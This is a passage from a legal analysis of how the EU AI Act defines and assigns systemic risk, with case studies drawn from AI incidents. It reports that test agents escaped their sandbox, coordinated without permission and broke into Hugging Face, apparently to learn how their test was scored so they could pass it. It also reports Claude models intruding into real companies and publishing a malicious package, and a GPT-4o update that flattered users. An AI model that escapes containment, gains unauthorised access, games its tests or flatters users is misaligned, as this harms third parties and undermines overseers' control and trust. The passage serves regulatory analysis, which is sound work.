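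The argument from access therefore works well for CB-1, where the concern is that many more people could attempt something. It works badly for CB-2, even though CB-2 is the higher threshold, because the concern there is that a handful of teams could do something new.

Barriers outside the value chain also affect every row of the table. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND, an American research organisation, recommends screening orders for the materials needed to make a weapon, in addition to limiting access to models and detecting misuse. If suppliers refused half of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded with a model's help, the number of added successes would halve, however many users the model had.

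### Is wider access a form of propagation?

A provider could object that this reading stretches the word "propagated". A rumour propagates when people repeat it, and a crack propagates when it spreads through metal. Nobody would say that a chain of hardware shops propagates burglary by selling crowbars in more towns. Similarly, a company that sells more accounts is distributing a service, and the misuser at the end of the chain passes nothing on.

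Ordinary English supports the objection, and so does the structure of Article 3(65). The definition makes wide reach optional, but it would be required if propagation meant only that many people have access. The best answer relies on the word "can". Reach is how widely people use a model now, whereas the propagation requirement depends on whether the dangerous capability *could* pass to many more people. A model with a thousand users might meet the requirement if its provider planned to sell it widely.

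That answer raises an earlier problem again. Almost any capability of a general-purpose model could pass to other companies, so the propagation requirement seems to exclude nothing. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, but its filters are meant to withhold the help a weapon-maker would want. If the filters work, the model spreads through the value chain without the dangerous capability, and the requirement would exclude that capability.

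A provider should not be able to use this distinction to avoid the assessment altogether, since the assessment is meant to test whether the filters work. The provider would first have to ask what could spread without the filters, as Anthropic does when it tests versions of its models that lack safeguards. The requirement still excludes very little at this stage. It becomes useful later, when the provider estimates how much danger remains in the products people can buy.

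The purpose of the rules also favours the wider meaning. Kierans and colleagues argue that the Act treats high-risk systems according to their particular uses, but regulates the most capable models because their capabilities can be dangerous whatever their intended use. A duty to assess such capabilities would lose much of its value if it covered only harms that spread from company to company. Recital 110, which refers to lower barriers to weapons, also supports the wider meaning. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reads the two texts together in the same way and includes biological weapons among the risks that can proliferate across value chains. The paper assumes this reading without defending it, so it shows only that specialists found the reading natural.

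Kierans and colleagues say that a systemic risk can arise before any specific deployment, even during training, when nothing has yet passed to a customer. That is a good reason to regulate capabilities early. But the argument may prove too much, because it makes propagation seem unnecessary for systemic risk and does little to explain what the word means.

The wider meaning fits the French text, because each new group of users makes an attack somewhere more probable. A provider relying on the German text could reply that having a billion users makes a poisoning in one building more likely but doesn't spread its effects any further. A court would probably reject that defence, but to do so it would have to give "propagated" a meaning few people would think of first.

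## One model failure: GPT-4o's faulty update and the Hugging Face breach

A model can also cause unintended harm. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that it encouraged some users' delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be connected to high-impact capabilities and be able to spread at scale. The flattery clearly meets only the second condition, because it could reach hundreds of millions of people but had little to do with advanced capabilities. The break-in clearly meets only the first, since it required abilities that few models have and had one main victim.

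### The update that flattered everyone

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

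The problem came from how OpenAI rewarded the model during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, various signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward agreement for its own sake. OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

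OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' positive response. The user trial had the same weakness as the thumbs-up button, since people who enjoy flattery will rate it well.

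A small trial is also likely to miss rare harms. Suppose the update leads one user in 100,000 to stop taking a necessary medicine, and 50,000 people take part in the trial. The expected number of cases is 0.5, so there is about a 61% chance that the trial contains none. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. At the same hypothetical rate, 5,000 of them would stop taking a necessary medicine. Fewer people were probably exposed, because not everyone who used ChatGPT that week used it while the update was live.

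The flaw could plausibly have reached products that other companies had built, but this is unconfirmed. OpenAI describes an update "in ChatGPT" and does not mention its programming interface. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* points out that developers could request "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that always led to the newest ChatGPT model. A counselling app that used this name could have become more flattering without its developer changing anything, while an app tied to a fixed version would have stayed the same.

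Even without those apps, the update is a good example of how a flaw spreads, if one company with an enormous audience can count as a value chain. In the case of the Grok images, it probably can. OpenAI could distribute the fix just as easily because the model ran on its own servers.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. OpenAI fixed the problem by returning to an earlier version of GPT-4o that flattered people less, which suggests that the danger came from the last stage of training and had little to do with how advanced the model was. Flattery from a more capable model may be more convincing and so more dangerous, but showing this would require comparing strong and weak models that flatter equally. Without that comparison, the update probably fails the level reading, under which frontier models must make a danger markedly greater. In any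 case, Article 55 did not require OpenAI to assess the update, because its duties only began to apply in August 2025.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A ChatGPT user who noticed the flattery could switch to a rival. How much switching protects against other kinds of failure depends on whether models from different companies fail in the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Overall agreement would reveal little, because two good models agree whenever both are right. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, while random choices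 among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company matched more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression for the 71-model leaderboard implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would match about 74% of the time. Being from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

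Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Students would also pick some wrong answers more often than others because they are more tempting, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The match rate can also rise while the number of identical errors falls, because more accurate models make fewer errors overall. Suppose two old models are both wrong on 20 questions out of 100 and give the same wrong answer on ten of them, while two new models are both wrong on eight and give the same wrong answer on six. The match rate is 50% for the old models and 75% for the new ones.

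Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms used the same model for the same job description, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people.

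Some of those applicants may have been unqualified. A shared model also doesn't make everyone worse off. In a second simulation, where each firm hired one person, the applicants who found jobs ended up at firms they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the top-ranked applicants received many offers and could choose among them. But a shared ranking concentrates rejection on the same people, which seriously harms them even if the average successful applicant gains.

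*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if ignorance were their only shared flaw. The correlations show that the models often miss in the same direction, but not how much of this comes from similar training.

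For copies of one model the effect on reliability is easier to state. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions in a group of *N* is:

**effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)**

With ten agents, this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. A simulated market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time. A hospital that checks one product's advice against nine others built on the same model gets much less reassurance than it would from nine independent products.

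These findings support the idea that a flaw in one model can affect its whole value chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns more generally that when companies keep licensing the same base models, the models' weaknesses spread to everything built on them. The findings about different companies' models fit Article 3(65) less well. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same security weaknesses in code written by groups of agents from different model families, so one attack might work against many programs. These models may fail together because their developers trained them on similar data in similar ways, even though nothing has passed from one provider to another.

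Kaufman and Scott's definition of systemic risk in finance, which includes parts moving together, would easily cover this. Article 55 covers it less well, because each provider must assess the risks of its own models, and no provider is responsible for what the models have in common.

### What the agents took from Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The tests used agents, which are copies of a model that work on a task by themselves using software tools. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use, so that it could see the models' full abilities. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's systems.

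According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained credentials for internal systems, accessed a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used an account on another company's storage service and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider. Modal said its platform itself was not compromised. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

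METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, so that they could pass anyway.

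METR's figures are approximate. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. But the two accounts are consistent on the main point, that agents attacked a company unrelated to their assigned tasks.

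The harm went directly from OpenAI's test to Hugging Face, without passing through a downstream provider, a deployer or an end user, and it did not depend on Hugging Face being OpenAI's customer. On a strict reading of the propagation requirement, a harm must move down the chain from provider to user, so the breach falls outside the definition of systemic risk however serious it was.

Agents inside OpenAI passed discoveries to each other and could build on them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys left behind by the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service. Harm spread in the ordinary sense of the word, but only within the company that made both models.

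### Could the breach have spread further?

Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it distributes models and datasets. If agents had secretly altered a popular model there, and 5,000 companies had then built it into their products, the harm would literally have moved through a value chain.

The evidence suggests that nothing like this happened. According to OpenAI, an agent changed one of Hugging Face's private code collections and proposed the change for inclusion, but the proposal was closed and the change did not reach any released software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and states that its published software was clean. Hugging Face published it on 16 July, three days after the intrusion, before it knew whose agents were responsible and while it was still checking whether customer data was affected.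 OpenAI's longer report from August is consistent with the disclosure.

Article 3(65) requires only that the impact *can* be propagated, so an impact that stopped spreading could still qualify. A provider that tests agents for their ability to break into computer systems should expect that one might reach a company that distributes software. For that reason, the Commission has the better argument, even though a provider could reply that the agents were trying to pass a test and had no use for a corrupted model on thousands of computers.

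The word "the" in "across the value chain" is also ambiguous. If it means the value chain of the model that causes the harm, a corrupted model on Hugging Face would not count, because its users would be customers of some other developer. If it means the AI industry's value chain in general, Hugging Face is near the middle of it. The heading of Article 25 of the Act refers to "the AI value chain" without tying it to one model, which gives the wider meaning some support. It would also be odd if a law about risks to the whole Union covered damage to a provider's own customers but not identical damage to other providers' customers.

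The breach meets the specificity requirement much more easily than the flattering update. Some of the security weaknesses the agents exploited were previously unknown, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI calls highly capable. OpenAI adds in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. If so, the danger will soon be harder to attribute to the most advanced models.

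### The package that ran on 15 systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three real companies in six of these runs, or about one in 23,500. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

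In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had never targeted. The package sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

This is a clearer spread of harm than anything known from the Hugging Face breach. The code reached systems nobody had chosen, and at one company the first intrusion led to another. Fifteen systems are hardly "at scale", but anyone can download software from a public registry. At the first hour's rate, the package would have run on 360 systems in a day. That estimate is very rough because automated scanners install new packages soon after they appear, so the first hour may not be typical. PyPI's own security system removed the package.

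Anthropic considers a different incident the most serious of the three. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose domain name matched the fictional target's, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. There is no sign that this harm spread, so a strict propagation requirement would exclude it.

The Anthropic cases also fit the specificity requirement less well than the OpenAI breach. Claude mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Anthropic says it found no complex vulnerabilities. A less advanced model left connected to the internet with the same instructions might have managed some of the same intrusions. The persistence needed for a long attack may still be specific to advanced models, but the incidents were not a controlled comparison with weaker models.

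As signatories of the Code of Practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have to assess loss of control whether or not it can propagate. A provider that has not signed could still rely on the Act's wording.

### Rules for a model before its release

Such a provider could also argue that the Act does not apply to tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exception. Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory and fits an accidental escape from a closed test badly.

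The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support a wider view. Under them, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the first phase, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. It includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. If a company pre-trains a model in January, tests it in July and sells it in October, then on the Commission's view it has to assess the risks of the July tests too. This agrees with Article 55, which expressly mentions risks from a model's development.

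The guidelines help less if the company never releases the model. OpenAI says it did not intend to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. A model that never leaves the laboratory is not placed on the market, and the company does not become a provider just because the model's lifecycle starts early.

This defence is weaker in OpenAI's case because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, was also involved in the breach. Agents running on it executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. These agents had fewer safeguards than the commercial version, but removing a safeguard does not create a new model under the guidelines. Article 55 can therefore apply to GPT-5.6 Sol whatever the status of the research model.

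Under the guidelines, models that a company regards as separate may also count as one. OpenAI says the model behind the activity of 19 July belongs to the same family as Astra, its next commercial model, but had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI does not say whether the two came from the same pre-training run, but if they did, the Commission could treat them as versions of one model.

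Recital 97 offers another argument for applying the Act to models that never leave the laboratory. It says the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others *and* people's rights are not affected. A break-in that exposes personal data would affect people's rights. But a recital cannot override the exclusion for research in Article 2(8). The safest conclusion is that the Act covers tests of models that a company sells or will sell, but is difficult to apply to purely internal models.

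This gap has little to do with the word "propagated", because even a definition that required only severe harm would leave open whether an unreleased model has a provider with duties under Article 55. But an unreleased model also has no downstream companies or users, so a provider can cite the missing value chain as a second argument that it has no such duties.

### Reporting a single death

The duty to report serious incidents does not depend on propagation. Article 3(49) covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

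- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If a flattering chatbot encouraged one man to stop taking his heart medicine and he died, the incident could qualify. An investigator would still have to show that the conversation contributed to the death, which may be difficult, but an indirect contribution would be enough.

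The Act requires providers to report "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report, which run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model | 5 days |
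| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider must report the hacking of a company sooner than a death, probably because an attack on computers may still be going on and an early warning can limit the damage. Possible spread thus seems to affect how quickly a provider must report, but not whether it must. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must also send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

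OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. It informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. Under the Code's five-day limit, its report to the AI Office would have been due on 25 July. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, which would make its deadline 29 July. It published its account on 30 July, though a public statement is separate from a report to the AI Office.

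An earlier event might have required a report before the attack on Hugging Face began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 5 July, OpenAI's security staff found that an internal software service had been compromised at administrator level and revoked the agents' credentials. If this was a "serious cybersecurity breach", the report was due by 10 July, one day before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious because the damage was then confined to its own research environment. The AI Office probably could not have stopped the attack with one day's notice either. But under a duty to report early incidents, someone at OpenAI would at least have had to decide how serious this one was.

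The Code is broader than the Act here, because Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches. A provider that has not signed the Code would have to report a breach only if it also caused one of the listed harms. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and stolen code is hard to describe as serious harm to property. Exposed personal data might bring the incident under fundamental rights. The definition refers to AI *systems*, which fits model providers only loosely, but this is less of a problem for these breaches because an agent with software tools is a system, and OpenAI had built this one itself.

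A report on a single incident can also affect the assessment of systemic risks, because the Code requires providers to consider past incidents when they list the dangers a model might pose. After a death linked to flattery, a provider would have good reason to list flattery. But it could then take flattery off the list on the ground that less advanced models flatter people just as much.

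## A dangerous model with few users: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic said the model was better than most people at finding and exploiting security weaknesses in software, and gave only about fifty organisations access to it. Unlike the ChatGPT update that flattered users, Mythos Preview had advanced capabilities and very few users. If a risk is systemic only when a model is widely used, Mythos Preview did not pose a systemic risk.

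### Who could use it, and what it could do

Anthropic chose 12 American technology companies as its main partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Another 40 organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also received access. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start. If a browser maker fixes a flaw in May, an attacker who gets a similar model in August cannot use that flaw against anyone who has installed the update.

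The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that it was the first model to complete all the steps on its own. It succeeded in three of ten attempts in April, and a newer version succeeded in six of ten in May. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because if both versions had the same 45% chance of success, their scores would still differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI also could not say with certainty whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

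On the specificity requirement, however, this evidence is better than any for the Grok images or the flattery. AISI gave models of different strength the same task, and only the most advanced one finished it. The level reading requires this kind of comparison, though a simulation cannot show how much more damage real attackers would do.

### Europe's attempts to get access

In mid-April the cyber models were "not yet available" in the EU, according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that by early May Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities, but no European bank had access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke of "four or five meetings" with the company, according to the Azerbaijani agency Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos*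 (2026). At the end of the month Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for more, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides argued for months about the terms, and White House restrictions on foreign access complicated the talks. In September, ENISA was testing a later model, Mythos 5, but it did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1 (Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)). OpenAI had already given the agency access to its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)).

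The Commission's legal position during these months was weaker than its officials suggested. Regnier said in April that Anthropic, as a signatory of the Code of Practice, had to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told Parliament in May that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August to operate in the EU. Both statements are about the company, but the duty to assess systemic risks applies only to each model that the company places on the Union market. A company that sells ten models in Europe and keeps an eleventh in the United States does not obviously owe that duty for the eleventh.

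Mythos Preview may still have been on the Union market. Under the Act, any supply "for distribution or use" there in the course of a commercial activity counts as making a model available, even if it is free of charge. Microsoft and Amazon have large operations in Europe. If their engineers in Dublin used the model on company software, the Commission could argue that Anthropic had supplied it for use in the Union. Some of the 40 unnamed organisations may also have been European. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

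The AI Office's later requests to Anthropic and OpenAI concern incidents during tests, so they do not settle whether a model with fifty users belongs in the systemic-risk class. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office sent the requests because it found that the documents the companies had volunteered about their agents' break-ins were insufficient.

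### Two routes into the systemic-risk class

Article 51(1) contains two conditions, and a model that meets either is in the class.

Under point (a), the model has high-impact capabilities. Regulators are supposed to establish this with technical tools such as benchmarks. Because benchmark results come late and are open to dispute, Article 51(2) also presumes such capabilities in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Farrell calls Mythos Preview Anthropic's largest model, and Carey counted about 25 models that had crossed the threshold by 2025, so Mythos Preview was almost certainly above it.

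Point (a) depends only on what a model can do, and nothing in it refers to customers, users, reach or spread. If a company sold one copy of a model to 300 million people and lent an identical copy to a single bank, the result under point (a) would be the same for both.

Under point (b), the Commission designates a model by decision, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The model must have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)", judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. These are the main ones:

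- the number of parameters
- the size and quality of the training data
- the computation used for training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among business users
- the number of registered end users

Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Roughly 52 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, about half a percent of that number even if all of them had been European businesses. But the Commission does not need the presumption, because it makes an overall assessment and can designate a model for its capabilities alone. Carey reasonably complains that the Act does not explain how to weigh the criteria against each other. Point (b) is also oddly worded, because it refers to an "impact" equivalent to those set out in point (a), which lists only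 capabilities.

Point (b) therefore lets the Commission consider how many people use a model, but no criterion covers whether a risk or its effects can be propagated. User numbers roughly indicate how far a capability has already spread, but they are a poor guide to how far it could spread.

Lawmakers emphasised capability because systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", as they wrote in *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act. They concluded that a model with such capabilities should be considered to present systemic risks. They added that thresholds "could take into account" how a provider will market a model or how many users it may affect. The present threshold does not depend on distribution, but the Commission could add it to the test through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Article 51(3) allows.

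### A provider with fifty customers

If Hacker and colleagues are right that a model must also meet Article 3(65), a provider could avoid the systemic-risk classification by showing that nothing about its model can propagate at scale. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from capability instead. Their introduction describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and capable of having a significant impact on the Union market. It omits the propagation requirement, although the Commission quotes the full definition a few pages later.

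Suppose a company is about to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold. It plans to sell access only to 50 European engineering firms, and it wants to argue that harm cannot propagate at scale with so few customers.

The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Since companies plan their computing needs in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins. In the notification, the company gives the figure to two significant digits, 3.0 × 10^25, and explains how it got that number.

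This timing weakens the company's argument. Like any other new model, this one has no customers on the day of notification. If having few current users were enough to avoid classification, every provider could make the same argument and then open sales the following month. The company therefore has to rely on its release plans, and the Commission has to decide how far to believe them.

When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue under Article 52(2) that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of "its specific characteristics". Paragraphs 34 to 39 of the Guidelines deal with the most obvious argument, that the model is not among the most advanced. The company bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add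 details of the model's design and training data.

The company might do well on this point. The Commission accepts that the level of the most advanced models rises over time, and it considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. If the leading models had used a hypothetical 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a model with 3 × 10^25 would have used about a seventeenth as much, and mediocre benchmark results could be enough to make the company's case. But the company would then win because its model was weak, not because it had only 50 customers.

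Now suppose that clever training has made the model as capable as the leading ones. The company must then argue that the model presents no systemic risk despite its high-impact capabilities. Under paragraph 33, this is possible, because highly capable models "typically" present systemic risks but may not always do so. The Commission's published answers also let a provider argue that there is no systemic risk "for other reasons" than a lack of capability. This supports Hacker and colleagues, since there could be no other reasons if capability alone determined systemic risk.

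The Guidelines argue for relying on capability because systemic risks are specific to high-impact capabilities. It follows that a model without those capabilities cannot present systemic risks, but not that every model with them does.

In paragraph 40, the Commission does not accept that a model should be left out of the class because of mitigations its provider has adopted or plans to adopt. This rules out the route that Hacker and colleagues illustrated with a frontier model that has near-perfect safeguards. In the Commission's view, the model still poses the risks, and the safeguards count later, when the provider shows how it has reduced those risks under Article 55.

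This rule is sensible because a provider whose safeguards kept it out of the class would have no duty to test whether those safeguards work. But the rule does not settle the company's argument, because the Guidelines do not mention restricted access or small customer numbers.

### Is a short customer list a mitigation?

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to reduce misuse. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* treats this kind of staged, vetted access as one of the measures providers are expected to use against systemic risk. So it is fairly clear that, under paragraph 40, Anthropic could not cite the restriction to avoid classification.

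The engineering company has a better case, because it did not choose a small market for safety. Its market may be small only because it charges a very high price. It could add that, under Annex XIII, the Commission considers the number of users when it assesses a model, which suggests that lawmakers regarded user numbers as a fact about the model itself.

However, Article 52(2) refers to the characteristics of the *model*, and a customer list is a fact about the seller. The company could cut its price to attract more customers without changing the model. Annex XIII covers "impact" as well as capabilities, so it had to include facts about the market, but nothing suggests that those facts were meant to help providers get their models out of the systemic-risk class.

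A workable test for distinguishing a model's characteristics from mitigations would be whether the feature remains when somebody copies the model to another computer. Suppose a provider trains a model without any material on computer security or biology, and the model is useless for attacks as a result. Every copy would lack that knowledge too, at least until someone trained it further, so by this test the lack is a characteristic, even if the provider left the material out for safety. The limit of 50 customers is a mitigation, whatever the provider's motive, because it stops working once someone makes an unauthorised copy.

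Providers outside the class have no duty under Article 55 to protect their models from theft, so an exemption would also free the company from that duty. The company would get the exemption by promising that only a few users will have access to the model, but a theft would break that promise.

The Commission would probably reject the argument, but first it would have to send the company a draft of its decision and hear its reply. The company's duties would continue in the meantime, because submitting arguments does not suspend them. If the Commission accepted the argument, the model would leave the class from the day the company was told of the decision. The company would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially, for example if it decided to sell to 5,000 firms. The Commission could also designate the model later under Annex XIII. These rules make exempting small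 providers less risky when growth is planned, but a company can't notify the Commission in advance that its model will be stolen.

### How few users can become many

Article 3(65) covers impacts that *can* be propagated, so the company must deal with what might happen after the first sale. A count of customers can miss most of the possible spread, because even an unlikely theft could give many more people access. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the 50 customers gives 100 employees access, for a total of 5,000 people. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that somebody steals the model and posts it online, where a million people could run it. The risk of theft then adds 10,000 people to the expected number with access, twice as many as the company has approved.

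A foreign intelligence service that stole the model would more likely keep it secret than publish it, so the capability would reach only one additional dangerous user. That could be disastrous, but it is hard to call it propagation "at scale", whether one counts the people with access or the companies in the value chain.

Deliberate release is a more ordinary route. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April, and by mid-June Europeans were using its successors. They lost access when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone outside the United States (Euronews, 2026). Fable has stricter safeguards than Mythos, so selling it widely does not make the full hacking ability widely available. Still, an April assessment that assumed a permanent limit of about fifty users would have been out of date within ten weeks.

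A third way harm can spread is through shared software, without the model gaining any users. According to Farrell, Mythos Preview found thousands of weaknesses in software that the internet depends on. If 10,000 companies run the same component, one person who knows of a flaw in it can attack all of them. The number of people with access to the model is therefore a bad measure of how far harm from its hacking ability could spread.

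A provider could object, as in the case of a contagious virus, that many of the victims may never have used the model, so the harm does not spread "across the value chain". The wording permits this defence, though it would be a strange one for a model whose main danger is that it breaks software. The Commission would be safer arguing that access to the model could widen.

Restricting access also has a drawback that the definition does not capture. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, who describes selective distribution as a "bottleneck" that could affect Europe's technological sovereignty. In the spring of 2026, several large American companies could use Mythos Preview to search their own systems for weaknesses, while European banks could not. If attackers had obtained a similar model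 that summer, the banks would have been less prepared because Mythos Preview had not reached them.

### Carey's criticism and the case for a bright line

Carey argues that the law has decided very little. He says lawmakers did not know what general-purpose models would do to society, and that they turned this ignorance into a legal category. The Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the rules and leaves the real decisions to the Commission, the drafters of the Code and the providers.

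Carey's main example is the computing threshold. A model just below 10^25 FLOP could be dangerous if a power grid depended on it, while one far above the threshold might be harmless. The threshold is also based on observations of older models, so the Commission can only adjust it after the technology has changed. Carey calls it an "empty formula-like obscurity," a phrase he takes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, and says it gives no substantive guidance on which dangers the law is meant to prevent. He compares it to EU rules on fishing nets that protected small fish. Scientists later began to suspect that catching the large ones damaged the stock.

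Carey is right about the content of systemic risk, and the confusion over "propagated" is good evidence for him. But he underrates the usefulness of a numerical threshold. Although the threshold doesn't identify which dangers to look for, it lets Anthropic know before training begins that it has to notify the Commission, because a company can estimate computation before anyone knows whether the finished model will complete a 32-step attack. A test of whether harm could propagate would be inconclusive at that stage, or its result would depend on the provider's sales plans.

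Hacker and colleagues also see legitimate reasons for a bright line, such as legal clarity, lighter burdens for small companies and better-focused enforcement. They object that the Act presents this practical choice as if it were a finding about risk. A limit of 10^25 FLOP is a reasonable way to choose whom to supervise, but falling below it, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP for example, is not evidence that a model is safe.

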